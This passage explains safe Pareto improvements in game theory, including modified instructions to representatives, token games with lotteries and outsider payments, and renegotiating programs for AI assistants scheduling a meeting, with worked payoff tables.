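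*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(Π(Γ<sup>*s*</sup>)) ≥ *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(Π(Γ)) for every player *i*, with certainty.

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the payoff to the original player, whatever goals the representative has.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can send an army or only its leader. An army always gives a country a better result, because it can invade a neighbour that has none. Both countries therefore send armies, which leaves them with a game like Chicken. The countries can instead instruct their representatives to send no army, and to treat a clash of demands as though it were still a war:

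| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Payoffs in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only Row demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Column demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise the payoffs stay the same, so both countries can tell that they won't lose from the new instructions without predicting how often the representatives will clash. For example, if each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

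The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. The countries must accept these assumptions, but they don't have to share a forecast or an idea of fairness. Each must also be able to see the other's instructions and make its own conditional on them. Otherwise, a country could secretly send an army against a neighbour that had none.

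In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone expects the representatives to defect, so instructing both to cooperate is a safe Pareto improvement. A binding agreement that gives Row 2.4 and Column 1.2 is also one, because both payoffs are above the 1 that each player gets from mutual defection. The players therefore still argue over which improvement to adopt, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of selecting between improvements.

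### Improvements without representatives

A country may find it hard to prove that its representative dreads a harmless clash as much as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for commitments that others can check by watching what the players do. In one of their methods, called a token game, the players first agree which actions, or which lottery over actions, each pair of written choices will lead to. They then write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time.

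For example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. The payoffs are 2 each if both make announcements, 5 and 0 if only one sends its navy, and −10 each if both do. The countries could also claim the whole seaway, but they normally wouldn't, because that would be worse for either of them whatever the other did. If they coordinate, however, one country can claim the whole seaway with its navy while the other claims it by announcement, for payoffs of 8 and −1. By using lotteries that include these outcomes, they can turn every payoff *v* in the original dispute into 0.6*v* + 2:

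| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

No country does worse in any row, and the structure of the game stays the same. So the countries can agree to the token game even if each expects to be the one that gets 5.

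This doesn't work in the Chicken game above, because there are no unused actions with better payoffs. Row's payoffs of 3 and 1 must both stay the same, since no change to the outcomes where only one driver swerves could help one driver without hurting the other. A rescaling that keeps both numbers the same can't change any other payoff, so a crash must still be worth 0. Letting the drivers pay each other doesn't help either.

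In *Expanding and Evaluating*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. Applied to Chicken, the method goes like this:

1. The drivers commit to both swerve on the road, which gives them 4 in total, whatever they write on paper.
2. Each writes "swerve" or "straight". They then pay each other so that each ends up with the Chicken payoff for what they wrote.
3. If both wrote "straight", each must end up with 0, so the 4 goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand.

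If the outsider thinks each driver will write "straight" half the time, the right is worth a quarter of 4, or 1. The drivers split the price, so each gains 0.5 whatever happens. If the outsider is correct, each driver's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, the most they could both get.

The drivers have to be able to transfer payoffs as though they were money. They must also not commit before the sale to what they will write, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The outsider takes an ordinary gamble and isn't guaranteed a gain.

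Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because they let one player gain at the other's expense. The researchers drew each payoff independently, so the results are weak evidence of how often real disputes allow such improvements.

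*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who must decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play. If one game is a safe improvement on the other, the outsider can choose it without predicting how Alice and Bob would play either one.

### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether players with definite beliefs about each other would choose to use such improvements. They begin with a case where readable code doesn't prevent a clash. Two people, Row and Column, have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Row and 1 to Column, Slot 2 is worth 1 to Row and 3 to Column, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both people get 0.

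Suppose Row thinks Column will probably submit a program that chooses Slot 2 unless Row's program is exactly "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. Row's best reply is then "always Slot 1". If Column believes the same about Row with the slots swapped, Column submits "always Slot 2" and both get 0, even though each chose well given a mistaken belief about the other.

The proposed remedy is a program that renegotiates:

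1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it sticks to the original outcome.

Here both programs could replace any clash with Slot 3, and each player would get 1 instead of 0. A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to refuse if they are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and they prefer renegotiation when it doesn't change their expected payoff.

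They also give a partial answer to the problem of choosing between improvements. Under similar assumptions, players are always willing to renegotiate at least until each gets the lowest payoff that player could receive in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game this is 1 each, the value of Slot 3. Column would get 1 even by giving in to Row completely, so Column gains nothing by being stubborn just to reach this point. The players can't count on more, because they may still disagree about any further improvement.

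The guarantee depends on the players keeping their original strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that players who expect a softer conflict may demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks. In Chicken, the drivers might agree to replace a crash with an outcome worth 1 each. Going straight is then worth 3 if the other driver swerves and 1 if not, while swerving is worth 2 or 1, so a driver never does worse by going straight. If both therefore go straight, each gets 1, less than the 1.5 they would have averaged by tossing coins in the original game.

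The other player may therefore refuse to take part unless the prospect of an improvement leaves demands unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. Under the first, a player's demands must be the same whether or not the other takes part. Under the second, which is stricter, they must be the same whatever the player *expects* the other to do. It is not yet clear whether agents need to meet the stricter condition. If they do, they may have to arrange for a safe improvement before they decide what to demand, which would give them another reason to commit early.
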